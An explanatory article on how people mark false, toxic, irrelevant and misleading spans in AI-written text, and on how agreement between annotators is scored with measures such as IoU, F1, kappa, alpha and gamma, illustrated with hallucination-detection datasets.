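# How reliably people mark factual errors and toxic passages in AI-written text

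## What do annotators mark in a model's output, and why?

AI companies and research groups pay people, called annotators, to read text written by language models and mark the passages that are false, toxic or irrelevant, following written instructions. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Any continuous stretch of text that an annotator marks, from one character to several sentences, is called a span. Developers use the marks to count how often a model goes wrong, to test software that looks for errors and to train new models, so a mistake in the marks can affect all three.

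Suppose someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and it answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and Lyon has fine restaurants. Only an idiot would ask." The tower opened in 1889. An annotator told to look for all three kinds of error would probably produce a record like the one below, in which each position is the number of characters from the start of the answer.

| Marked text | Start | End | Category |
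|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 28 | 31 | factual error |
| and Lyon has fine restaurants | 34 | 62 | irrelevant |
| Only an idiot would ask | 65 | 87 | toxic |

The text doesn't determine those boundaries, so a second annotator might mark "opened in 1899" (characters 18 to 31) and only the word "idiot" (characters 73 to 77). The two annotators have found the same faults but marked different spans, and the credit given for partial overlap depends on the scoring formula.

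Real records look much the same. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment in training a model on such marks, stored each mark as a category, a start and an end. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses, also recorded a reason. In one example, a model recommends a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The passage supplied to the model recommends weeks 20 to 32 for the scan, but weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The error lies in joining two facts rather than in any single word, and the annotator marked the whole phrase.

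When several people mark the same answer, a dataset can record where they disagree, as in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in finding errors in model output across 14 languages. The organisers asked annotators to highlight the fewest characters that would need editing, with Wikipedia as the only evidence (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) describes two kinds of label in the resulting data. Hard labels list the positions that count as wrong. Soft labels give each span a probability, so a word marked by three of five annotators would get 0.6. In one example, the question asks what the swimmer Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, and the model answers that "Petra van Stoveren" won silver in Beijing in 2008. The name, medal, year and city are all wrong, and the fewest-characters rule makes them several short spans instead of one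 long one.

### Three kinds of error

Researchers usually call a factual error in model output a hallucination, meaning content that the chosen source of evidence does not support. Irrelevant content may be true but does not help answer the question. Toxic content insults, demeans or threatens people.

Annotators can check a date by looking it up, but whether a clause about restaurants belongs in an answer about a tower depends on what the person asking wanted. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem. They showed annotators a human-written answer to each question so that everyone would start from the same reading of the question and the same idea of a good reply, but told them to check facts strictly against the supplied passages. Even so, they later discarded most of the marks under five words in the category for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, because such short marks usually carried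 little information or came from workers who were being very strict.

Toxicity depends even more on the reader. "Idiot" can be an insult to a stranger, a joke between friends or a piece of dialogue in a novel, and annotators can disagree about which of these a given sentence resembles. Wu and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, instead of asking people to mark toxic passages. The scores still relied indirectly on human judgement, because Perspective's developers had trained it on millions of comments that people had labelled.

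Marking factual errors also takes some judgement. Niu and colleagues split these errors into evident and subtle ones. A wrong number is an evident error. A subtle conflict might be a word that implies a different severity than the source does, and a subtle invention might be a sentiment that the model inferred from a restaurant review.

The category a passage is given also depends on the instructions. Wu and colleagues had workers look for factual errors only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Those three faults made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%, but a different order of checking could have changed the shares. In the Eiffel Tower answer, a worker following this rule would not check whether Lyon's restaurants are good, because that passage would already be marked as irrelevant. When an answer omits something important, it contains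 no text to mark for that fault. The workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete, and they marked the missing sentences in the source passages instead.

### False according to a source, or false in the world

"Hallucination" covers two different standards, and the same passage can fail one and pass the other. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set them out precisely. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the one-word reference "Paris":

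| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | passes | passes |
| Lyon | fails | fails |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | fails | fails |
| Paris, the capital of France | fails | passes |

The last row is where the standards part. The extra phrase is true, but it is not in the reference. ("I am not sure" is no hallucination under factual correctness, however useless it may be.)

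To apply the factual standard, the annotators in this project checked each specific claim in an answer against the reference. If the reference did not settle whether a claim was true, they used Wikipedia or a web search. A single false claim was enough to fail the whole answer. Valjakka and colleagues then asked AI models to label the same answers under each standard. On 300 answers from one small model, GPT-5.4 with reference-faithfulness instructions flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had passed. With factual-correctness instructions, it wrongly flagged only 40, but it missed 17 failures, up from none. Most of the apparent disagreement between the annotator and GPT-5.4 therefore came from applying different standards.

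Which standard is right depends on the system. Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and the model then answers from them. In these systems, an unsupported claim is a fault even if it happens to be true. Niu and colleagues, who studied such systems, counted a police officer's name as a hallucination if it did not appear in the source, reasoning that models often get such details wrong and that their stored knowledge goes out of date. They flagged these possibly true additions separately so that other researchers could leave them out. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and treated "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as errors.

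Annotators check a model's output against a source much more often than against outside knowledge. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Most compared the output with the text the model was given. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and eleven did not make clear what the annotators had checked against. A published hallucination rate therefore may not measure how often the output is false. If the source contains a wrong date and the model repeats it, an annotator who follows the usual instructions will not mark it.

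### Who does the marking

Schmidtová and colleagues found that annotators were most often students and crowdworkers, with experts close behind. Crowdworkers take small paid tasks through an online platform. Wu and colleagues hired theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best known of these platforms. They read about 70 attempts at a five-question qualification task and kept 15 people, who earned roughly $16.50 an hour.

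Other projects use trained workers, who do such tasks for longer and under closer supervision. Niu and colleagues hired people with a degree in English, communications or a similar subject through a professional vendor and paid $25 an hour. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds and audited their work for systematic mistakes.

Some annotators are domain experts, who have professional training in the subject of the text. One evaluation in the survey defined hallucination as wrong or missing information that could lead to errors in a patient's treatment after leaving hospital, which would be hard for someone without medical training to judge. Sixteen papers required expertise in some field, though that field was sometimes linguistics or computer science. Twelve gave no information on who the annotators were.

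### What the marks are for

The simplest use of annotators' marks is to count how often each model makes errors. In *RAGTruth*, six models from 2023 responded to the same 2,965 prompts. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 406 of GPT-4's responses (about 14%) and in 1,953 of those from the much smaller Mistral-7B (about 66%). Neither figure includes errors that the annotators missed.

Researchers also use annotators' marks as the correct labels when they test detectors, programs that read a model's answer and flag likely errors. Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on their own dataset, and none reached 0.7 on F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right (1 is perfect). But these scores are reliable only if the labels are. Without changing the detectors, they flipped 15% of the labels at random, and the score of one detector,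 a language model instructed to judge the answers, fell from 0.69 to 0.61. Another detector's score rose from 0.68 to 0.76 when they replaced the human labels with an AI model's.

Annotations have the widest effect when developers use them for training, usually through a reward model, which is a second model that outputs only a score for a piece of text. To build one, developers typically show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual formula, called Bradley-Terry, converts how far the first answer's score exceeds the second's into the probability that a person would prefer the first. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%.

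Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses those scores to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wu and colleagues ran 80,000 rounds of this for question answering, with a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which helps keep the prose fluent. Nobody reads the answers during training. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preference, and that proxy can keep rewarding whatever its annotators consistently got wrong.

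A single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentences were good or bad. With marked spans, developers can train a separate reward model for each type of error and give a reward after every sentence or phrase, so the penalty for "1899" falls on the sentence with the wrong date. Marking spans can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that people took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the spans they liked and disliked and gave reasons. Instead of training a reward model, the researchers had the language model rewrite each disliked span and trained it directly to prefer the new version to the old. Span labels have since been used for programming assistants too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training them on positive, neutral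 and negative labels from human feedback, where one span covers everything the assistant did for a single request.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two annotators agree when they give the same label to the same text, and they are accurate when that label is correct. If both fail to mark the error "1899", they agree on that word but are both wrong.

Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because a researcher needs only the two sets of marks. Measuring accuracy also requires something to check the marks against, often a slower and more careful round of human review. Even so, 27 of the 64 evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues reported no agreement figure.

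Chen and colleagues report both, which is rare. After training, their annotators were individually right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, the shared label was right 89% of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a label is right, but about one agreed label in nine was still wrong. If two such annotators made mistakes independently on a yes-or-no label, their shared labels would be right about 92% of the time, since 0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92. The measured value is slightly lower, which may mean that people tend to get the same sentences wrong, although the inputs are too rough to prove it.

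Low agreement does not necessarily mean that annotators were careless. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators showed negligible agreement on the exact spans they liked or disliked. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might well have agreed with another's complaint about it. This is a reasonable defence of low agreement when the task is to record preferences, but a weak one when it is to mark factual errors such as a wrong date.

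High agreement also applies only to the standard the annotators used. Valjakka and colleagues had two people label 300 answers for factual correctness, and they agreed on 271. The researchers caution that similar agreement on faithfulness to a reference text would not show that the labels track the truth. Two people who mark every unsupported detail as an error can agree almost perfectly, but both would mark "Paris, the capital of France" as an error if the reference didn't say that Paris is the capital.

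## How is agreement on marked spans measured?

Researchers have no single score for agreement on marked spans, and the same three annotators can appear to agree completely or hardly at all depending on which score is used. Suppose another answer about the Eiffel Tower says it was "completed in 1899" (the right year is 1889). All three annotators catch the wrong date, but A marks "1899" (4 characters), B marks "in 1899" (7 characters, counting the space), and C marks the whole phrase (17 characters).

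The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of units that annotators label the same way. If the unit is a sentence, raw agreement here is 100%, because all three put a mark in the same sentence. If the unit is a character, A and B agree on 14 of the 17 characters (82%), while A and C agree on only 4 (24%). But if the phrase sits in an answer of 200 characters and nobody marks anything else, A and C agree on 187 of the 200 (93.5%), most of which neither of them marked.

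### Scoring the overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) leaves the unmarked text out:

IoU = text that both annotators marked ÷ text that at least one of them marked

A and B share 4 of the 7 characters they cover between them, so their IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. For A and C it is 4/17, or 0.24. The length of the answer doesn't affect either value.

Span F1 is the score used for detectors, applied to two people by treating one annotator's marks as the correct ones. Precision is the share of the second annotator's marks that match the first's, and recall is the share of the first's marks that the second also made:

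F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If A's marks are treated as correct, B has a precision of 4/7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 8/11, or 0.73. Swapping the two annotators swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. When the units are characters, F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so for one pair of annotators on one text, each score can be calculated from the other. F1 can also be calculated over words. *BAIT* (2026), a set of news articles in which two annotators marked passages that might bias a reader, reports an average word-level F1 of 0.50 across nine categories.

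Other researchers count whole spans, which requires a rule for when two spans match. *CuRIAM* (2023), a collection of annotated US Supreme Court opinions, reports F1 under two rules. The first accepts only identical spans, and the second accepts any overlap if the category is the same. In the Eiffel Tower example, every pair of annotators scores 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

| Score | A and B | A and C | B and C |
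|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raw agreement, characters of the phrase | 82% | 24% | 41% |
| IoU, characters | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| F1, characters | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| F1, identical spans only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1, any overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching rule matters a good deal in real data too. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators marked units of argument in citizens' contributions to public consultations. For the same set of marks, F1 was 0.72 when the shared words had to make up at least half of each span, and 0.42 when the spans had to match exactly.

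### More than two annotators

IoU was designed for two sets, and researchers have extended it to larger groups in several ways. One could divide the text that all three annotators marked by the text that any of them marked, which gives 4/17 (0.24) in the example. One could also average the IoU of the three pairs, which gives 0.41. *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, the report on the Mu-SHROOM competition, uses a third formula, also under the name IoU:

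score = all marks added together ÷ (number of annotators × text that anyone marked)

In this example, the score is (4 + 7 + 17) ÷ (3 × 17) = 28/51, or 0.55. With two annotators, the score equals (1 + IoU) ÷ 2, so A and B, whose IoU is 0.57, would get 0.79. Two annotators who marked completely different passages would get 0.5, although their IoU would be 0. The lowest possible score is 1 divided by the number of annotators.

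The score also tends to fall as annotators join, even if each new one is as careful as the last, because each extra person can add to the text that somebody marked but can't remove any of it. The Mu-SHROOM organisers found lower agreement in larger groups when they drew random groups of two to six annotators from their English, Spanish and Chinese data. Suppose each annotator marks each doubtful character in a long text with probability p, independently of the others. The expected score is then roughly p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) for n annotators. If p is 0.5, the score is 0.67 for two annotators, 0.57 for three and 0.51 for six. The stricter version, which requires everyone to have marked the text, falls much faster, from 1/3 to 1/7 to 1/63. The average over pairs stays near 1/3 for all three group sizes, which makes it the safest version for comparing groups of different sizes.

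### Correcting for chance

Two people who marked sentences at random would still agree on some of them. Chance-corrected scores subtract that amount and show how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, estimates chance agreement from how often each one marks a unit. If A marks a share a of the units and B marks a share b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

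Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on each unit, averaged over all units. For example, a character that two of three people marked scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all annotators' labels that are marks.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

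alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that the alpha score came out of content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. The score works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it allows some disagreements to count more than others.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show algebraically that alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, an older score that pools the two annotators' labels before calculating chance agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators assign simple categories and no labels are missing. Kappa and pi usually differ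 only slightly. In Artstein and Poesio's example of two people sorting 100 utterances, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341.

If one annotator marks freely and the other sparingly, Cohen's formula assumes less chance agreement than the pooled scores do, so this difference lowers the final score less. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled scores for judging whether new annotators with the same instructions would produce the same labels. Developers usually want to know this, because they often have several people mark a small sample and then give each remaining text to one person.

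### Rare errors

Suppose two annotators read 100 sentences and each marks five as false, but never the same five.

| | B marks | B leaves unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 0 | 5 |
| **A leaves unmarked** | 5 | 90 |

Raw agreement is 90%, slightly below the 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% expected if two people each marked 5% of sentences at random. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or −0.05. If the annotators had marked one of their five sentences in common, raw agreement would have been 92% and kappa 0.16.

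Something similar happened in *BAIT*. Two annotators judged whether each of 50 articles appealed to what everyone else thinks or does. They agreed on 45, but the first had marked only three articles and the second four, so they can have marked only one in common. Chance agreement was 0.87 and kappa was 0.23. Kappa is also very unstable with so few marked articles. If the first annotator had not marked the shared article, kappa would have been −0.06, and if the second had marked one more of the articles the first had marked, it would have been 0.46. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement score, and readers need one most when errors are rare.

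When raw agreement is high but kappa is low, some statisticians see a defect in the formula and call it the kappa paradox. One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which James lists as less sensitive to rare categories. For the table above, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the score is 0.89, which is oddly high for two people who never found the same error.

Artstein and Poesio accept that most labels can be correct in such a case, because most units belong to the common category. They still defend the low kappa, because reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and only the rare category tests whether they can. This seems right for error marking, since the annotators were hired to find errors.

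Their algebra also shows that when errors are rare and both annotators mark about the same number, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made. A kappa of 0.6 then means that about four in ten of each annotator's marks are missing from the other's.

### How much unmarked text is there?

When annotators label whole sentences, it is easy to count the ones that neither marked, which are the 90 in the table's lower right cell. When they choose their own spans, there is no definite number of unmarked spans to count. The phrase *Completed in 1899*, for example, contains one error and any number of stretches that could have been marked but were not. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a comparison of human and AI annotators, rules out Cohen's kappa for this reason.

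A common way round the problem is to treat every character or word as a unit. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023), for instance, calculates alpha over characters. The score then depends on the choice of unit and on the amount of clean text around the marks, as the Eiffel Tower example shows:

| Units counted | Kappa, A and B | Kappa, A and C |
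|---|---|---|
| The 3 words of the phrase | 0.40 | 0 |
| The 17 characters of the phrase | 0.61 | 0 |
| A 200-character answer | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| An answer of unlimited length | 0.73 | 0.38 |

C gets 0 in the first two rows because an annotator who marks everything agrees with A only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa for all three annotators also rises, from −0.03 over the phrase to 0.51 over the 200-character answer.

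The last row matches the character F1 scores given earlier, as expected. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* shows that when one side's marks all lie inside the other's, kappa approaches F1 as the number of units that neither side marks grows without limit. Character-level kappa therefore adds little to F1 for long answers with few errors.

The chance correction is doubtful here as well. An annotator who marks "1899" has made one decision, while the formula counts four independent ones.

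### Scores designed for spans

Krippendorff adapted alpha to what content analysts call unitizing, in which annotators decide both where the units are and how to label them. In the original 1995 version, as Artstein and Poesio describe it, the disagreement between two overlapping spans is found by squaring the length of the part at each end that only one span covers, then adding the squares. A and B differ by 3 characters at one end, so their disagreement is 9. A and C differ by 13, which gives 169. If a span overlaps nothing the other annotator marked, the disagreement is the square of its whole length, so someone who missed the error would differ from A by 4², or 16. Before the correction for chance, C's overlong mark therefore counts more than ten times as heavily as missing the error. This makes the measure a poor fit for error marking, where most users would rather have a loose mark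 than none.

Alpha for spans now has several versions. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) withdrew an earlier simplification after French researchers found that it was insensitive to some differences, and set out replacements that measure different kinds of agreement. In the paper's worked example, two annotators mark nine spans between them and give each a value from 1 to 5. Agreement on which text to mark is 0.34. Agreement on the spans and their values together is 0.49, with the values treated as unordered categories. Agreement on the values alone, where both annotators marked the text, is 0.74, with the values treated as points on a numerical scale. If a paper reports "alpha" for spans without naming the version, the figure could come from any of them.

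Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, begins by working out which of one annotator's spans corresponds to which of the other's. Each possible pairing has a cost for the difference in position and another for any difference in category, and a span left without a partner has a fixed cost, normally 1. A program searches for the set of pairings with the lowest total cost. Then

gamma = 1 − lowest cost found ÷ average cost for randomly rearranged marks

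The usual version of the position penalty adds the distance between the two starts to the distance between the two ends, divides the sum by the combined length of the spans, and squares the result. This gives (3/11)², or 0.07, for A and B, and (13/21)², or 0.38, for A and C. Both are below 1, so gamma penalizes a badly placed boundary less than a missed error. Two marks that are close together but don't touch can also get some credit under gamma, but not under IoU or F1.

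Gamma is undefined when one annotator marks nothing, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* notes that such texts have to be skipped. In error marking, this excludes every text where one person found errors and the other found none, which can make agreement look better than it was. F1 has a related weakness, because it gives annotators no credit when both correctly mark nothing.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, measured agreement on labels that are sets. For example, an annotator might label one passage both "irrelevant" and "factual error". MASI similarity is the IoU of the two sets multiplied by a weight: 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they otherwise overlap, and 0 if they share nothing. If a second annotator chose only "irrelevant", the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Subtracting the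 similarity from 1 gives a distance that researchers can use to measure disagreement in alpha. A span can also be treated as a set of characters, which gives A and B a similarity of 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38.

Different versions of this formula give different results. For the sets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, one version of NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, gives a distance of 0.665. An older version of the same function, in NLTK's *Distance Metrics*, leaves out the weight and gives 0.5. Artstein and Poesio print the formula as a product of two distances, which would give 0.17.

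### When is a score good enough?

Artstein and Poesio write that deciding what counts as adequate agreement is "little more than a black art". Many papers describe kappa scores using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which calls scores up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Asian hate speech detection on Twitter during COVID-19* uses the same bands but calls the lowest "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good". *The GDN-CC Dataset* uses Landis and Koch's scale to describe a kappa of 0.54, for sorting arguments into types, as moderate. Krippendorff is much stricter, requiring at least 0.8 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, so a score of 0.54 would not support even a tentative conclusion.

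The scale gives inconsistent labels in the Eiffel Tower example. For the same marks, agreement between A and B is "fair" if one counts the words of the phrase (0.40) and "substantial" if one counts the characters of a 200-character answer (0.72). When errors are rare, "substantial" can also describe two annotators who each miss almost four in ten of the other's marks. The scale was also meant only for kappa and related measures, and James points out that F1 and gamma have no standard scale. *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024) calls a gamma of 0.81 high and concludes that its guidelines are reliable, but there is no accepted benchmark for a high gamma.

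James concludes that scores for marked spans mean more in relative than in absolute terms. Comparisons inside one study are the safest, for example between two categories of error that the same people marked under the same rules, although for kappa even these categories should be about equally common. Across studies, it depends on the score:

| Score | Comparable across studies if they share |
|---|---|
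| Raw agreement, kappa, alpha | the unit, the set of labels and roughly the same frequency of errors |
| IoU or F1 on characters or words | the unit, the way of averaging, and the number of annotators (unless averaged over pairs) |
| F1 on whole spans | the matching rule |
| Alpha for unitizing, gamma, MASI | the version, the settings and the treatment of texts without marks |

Some agreement scores can be converted into others. With two annotators, doubling a Mu-SHROOM score and subtracting 1 gives ordinary IoU, and this also works for an average over many texts. The formula that turns IoU into F1 is exact for a single text but only approximate for an average, because it is not linear. A published kappa can be converted into IoU only if the paper also reports how much text each annotator marked. Publishing each annotator's marks, as the Mu-SHROOM organisers did, is therefore most useful,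 because other researchers can then calculate whichever score they need.

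## How well do annotators agree on false, misleading and irrelevant passages?

Annotators agree fairly well on whether a text contains a false statement, less well on exactly which words are false, and often poorly on whether a passage is misleading. Published agreement scores for such passages range from 0.05 to 0.87, but many measure different things. The spread comes partly from the scoring formulas and the number of annotators, and partly from the texts and the evidence annotators could check.

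### Fourteen languages under one set of rules

Mu-SHROOM allows the widest comparison, because its organisers used the same instructions in 14 languages. They read 200 Wikipedia pages for most languages (100 each for Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi) and wrote one question about each page that had a definite answer, such as a name, a number or a place. They generated several answers to each question, using 38 openly available models in all, and picked one for annotation.

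Annotators saw the question, the answer and the Wikipedia page together. They had to highlight whatever the page did not support, marking as few characters as possible. The organisers also asked them to mark conservatively and to favour words that carry meaning, such as nouns and main verbs, over words like "the" and "of". Annotators could consult other Wikipedia articles if they noted which ones.

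These rules leave some room for disagreement. In the guidelines' example, someone asks in which centuries William II of Angoulême lived, and the model's answer adds a nickname, "William the Good". If Wikipedia doesn't mention the nickname, an annotator looking for unsupported text would mark it, but one looking for the smallest edit that gives a correct answer to the question might not.

In most languages the same three people marked every answer. On the test answers, agreement in the eleven languages with three annotators ranged from 0.71 (Czech) to 0.87 (Italian) on the organisers' version of IoU. Agreement was lower for Chinese (0.58), Spanish (0.51) and English (0.49), but these languages had more annotators, with six for each Spanish answer, up to six for Chinese and up to twelve for English. The organisers' formula tends to give larger groups lower scores, which explains part of the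 gap.

The measure does not explain all of it, though. After drawing smaller random groups of annotators from the three languages, the organisers concluded in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that group size could not account for all the disagreement. A simple calculation points the same way. With n annotators the lowest possible score is 1/n, so the scores can be rescaled to start from 0:

rescaled score = (score − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

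Among characters that at least one annotator marked, the average share of the other annotators who marked them too was about 0.8 for Italian, just under 0.6 for Czech and 0.4 for Spanish. The true gap between languages is probably somewhat smaller, because larger groups of annotators also make more stray marks, and rescaling doesn't correct for those.

Working conditions may explain some of the rest. In English and Chinese, each annotator marked only about 20 answers, and the organisers didn't brief them, although they briefed the annotators for the other twelve languages. Three people who mark 200 answers each have more time to develop consistent habits. This can't be the full explanation, because the Spanish annotators were briefed. The organisers also wonder whether errors are different in languages for which models have plenty of training data. This can't be determined from their data,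 because each language had its own mix of models and questions. For instance, one model produced more than 85% of the Hindi test answers.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) had little success reproducing the English marks. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes their detector, which had the best average ranking in the competition. While building it, they marked the English practice answers themselves and compared their marks with the text that most of the official annotators had highlighted. Their average IoU was 0.43, with individual team members ranging from 0.37 to 0.48, while their best detector reached 0.57 on the same answers. They suggest that they did worse because they lacked the exact reference pages and may have followed slightly different rules. Either would be a reason to doubt that the English marks depend only on the text.

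### Answers chosen for their errors

Mu-SHROOM is weak evidence on whether annotators agree that an answer contains an error. The organisers selected answers that appeared to contain errors, and their instructions for building the test data were to remove answers without any. Annotators could write "NO HALLUCINATION" in a comment box, but only a handful of answers ended up without an error. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well annotators agree on where the errors are.

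Choosing these models' outputs at random might not have changed much. The organisers also checked 100 random outputs in each of nine languages and counted between 46 factual mistakes (in Basque) and 97 (in Arabic). A model that rarely makes mistakes would give mostly correct answers, and annotators would first have to agree on which ones were wrong.

The organisers also found that detectors did slightly better on answers that annotators had marked consistently. The rank correlation between annotators' agreement on an answer and the detectors' IoU on it ranged from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Disagreement among annotators may not be what lowered the detectors' scores, because some errors, such as a plainly wrong date, are easier for both people and software to find. On average, detectors scored highest in Italian (0.51) and lowest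 in Spanish (0.31), as annotators' agreement would suggest, but they scored 0.37 in both Czech and Chinese, although the Czech annotators agreed more.

### Does an error exist, and where does it end?

A low agreement score can mean that one annotator missed an error, or that both found it but marked different boundaries. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports "genuine disagreement" over boundaries, but its single score combines the two problems. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate them by scoring the same marks under a strict rule and a lenient one.

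The texts were 280 fake news stories written by people, not language models, and each was paired with a real story. Crowdworkers wrote 240 of them by imitating a real article's topic, style and length. The other 40 were false reports about public figures that were already circulating online. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics compared each fake story with its real counterpart, sentence by sentence, and marked the shortest span of text that clearly conveyed each false detail. They could not use any other evidence.

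The annotators practised on 30 stories over several rounds, discussing their differences and revising the guidelines each time. By the end, F1 was 0.76 when only identical spans counted as matches and 0.85 when any overlap did. Disagreements about where a span began or ended accounted for about 0.10 of the 0.24 shortfall from perfect agreement under the strict rule. The rest came from passages that only one annotator had marked. On 30 stories from the finished dataset, the scores were 0.70 and 0.85, so boundary disagreements made up nearly half of the shortfall.

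Annotators never stopped disagreeing about whether to mark some passages as one error or several. Suppose the real article says that a company opened a factory in Ohio in March, and the fake one says that it "closed a warehouse in Texas in June". One annotator could mark the whole phrase as a single invented event, while another could mark "closed", "warehouse", "Texas" and "June" as four altered details. Both would have noticed the same falsehood, but none of their spans would match exactly, and one would count one error where the other counted four.

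Liu and colleagues accept that both versions are often defensible. For the 30 stories from the finished dataset, they looked for such disputes and chose the split version whenever both seemed valid. The reported scores were calculated after this step, so two people working alone would probably agree less. Even so, the strict score was lower than at the end of practice, which suggests that more detailed guidelines may not get rid of boundary disputes.

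### Misleading passages and other kinds of error

Annotators can also agree on the location of an error and disagree on what kind it is. This is a particular problem for misleading passages, which may contain no false word. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2026), in *HotelCheckSpan*, collected marks on short hotel summaries written by language models. Their annotators used three categories:

- **Incorrect:** the passage contradicts the hotel's description.
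- **Misleading:** it takes information from the description out of context.
- **Not checkable:** the description doesn't contain the information.

The summaries are meant to attract customers, so some exaggeration is allowed. "A local gem" is not an error, even though nothing in the description supports it. But suppose a summary calls a hotel convenient for a shopping mall that is 20 minutes away by car. Whether that is misleading depends on what the annotator thinks a traveller would expect.

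The researchers found that agreement on whole summaries can hide disagreement on spans. For example, two annotators may both reject a summary but object to different phrases in it. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Real-World Summarization* (2025), gives figures for these categories. They hired 124 crowdworkers to mark 496 summaries, two to each summary. When overlapping marks counted as agreement regardless of category, F1 was 0.34 for hotels with long descriptions and 0.28 for those with short ones. When the category also had to match, F1 fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

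For short descriptions, the agreement score fell by more than 60%, from 0.28 to 0.11, when the marks also had to match in category. The annotators had found not-checkable content in 20% of summaries, misleading content in 19% and incorrect content in 7%. If they had assigned categories at random in those proportions, about 38% of overlapping marks would have matched. Roughly that share of the score remained, so their choice of category may have been little better than chance. A 2026 study of text generated from data, covered in a later section, also found almost no agreement on what was misleading.

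These scores are a poor guide to what careful annotators could do. Each person's batch included two summaries with obvious errors, one of which described views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed these checks, despite a bonus for doing so. The researchers used the marks anyway because they could not annotate enough summaries themselves.

The marks were also often wrong. When experts from the hotel business reviewed 60 of them, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error. This happened more with long descriptions, yet annotators agreed more on those. A possible reason is that two people who overlook the same sentence in a long description will both mark a true claim as unsupported, which the score counts as agreement.

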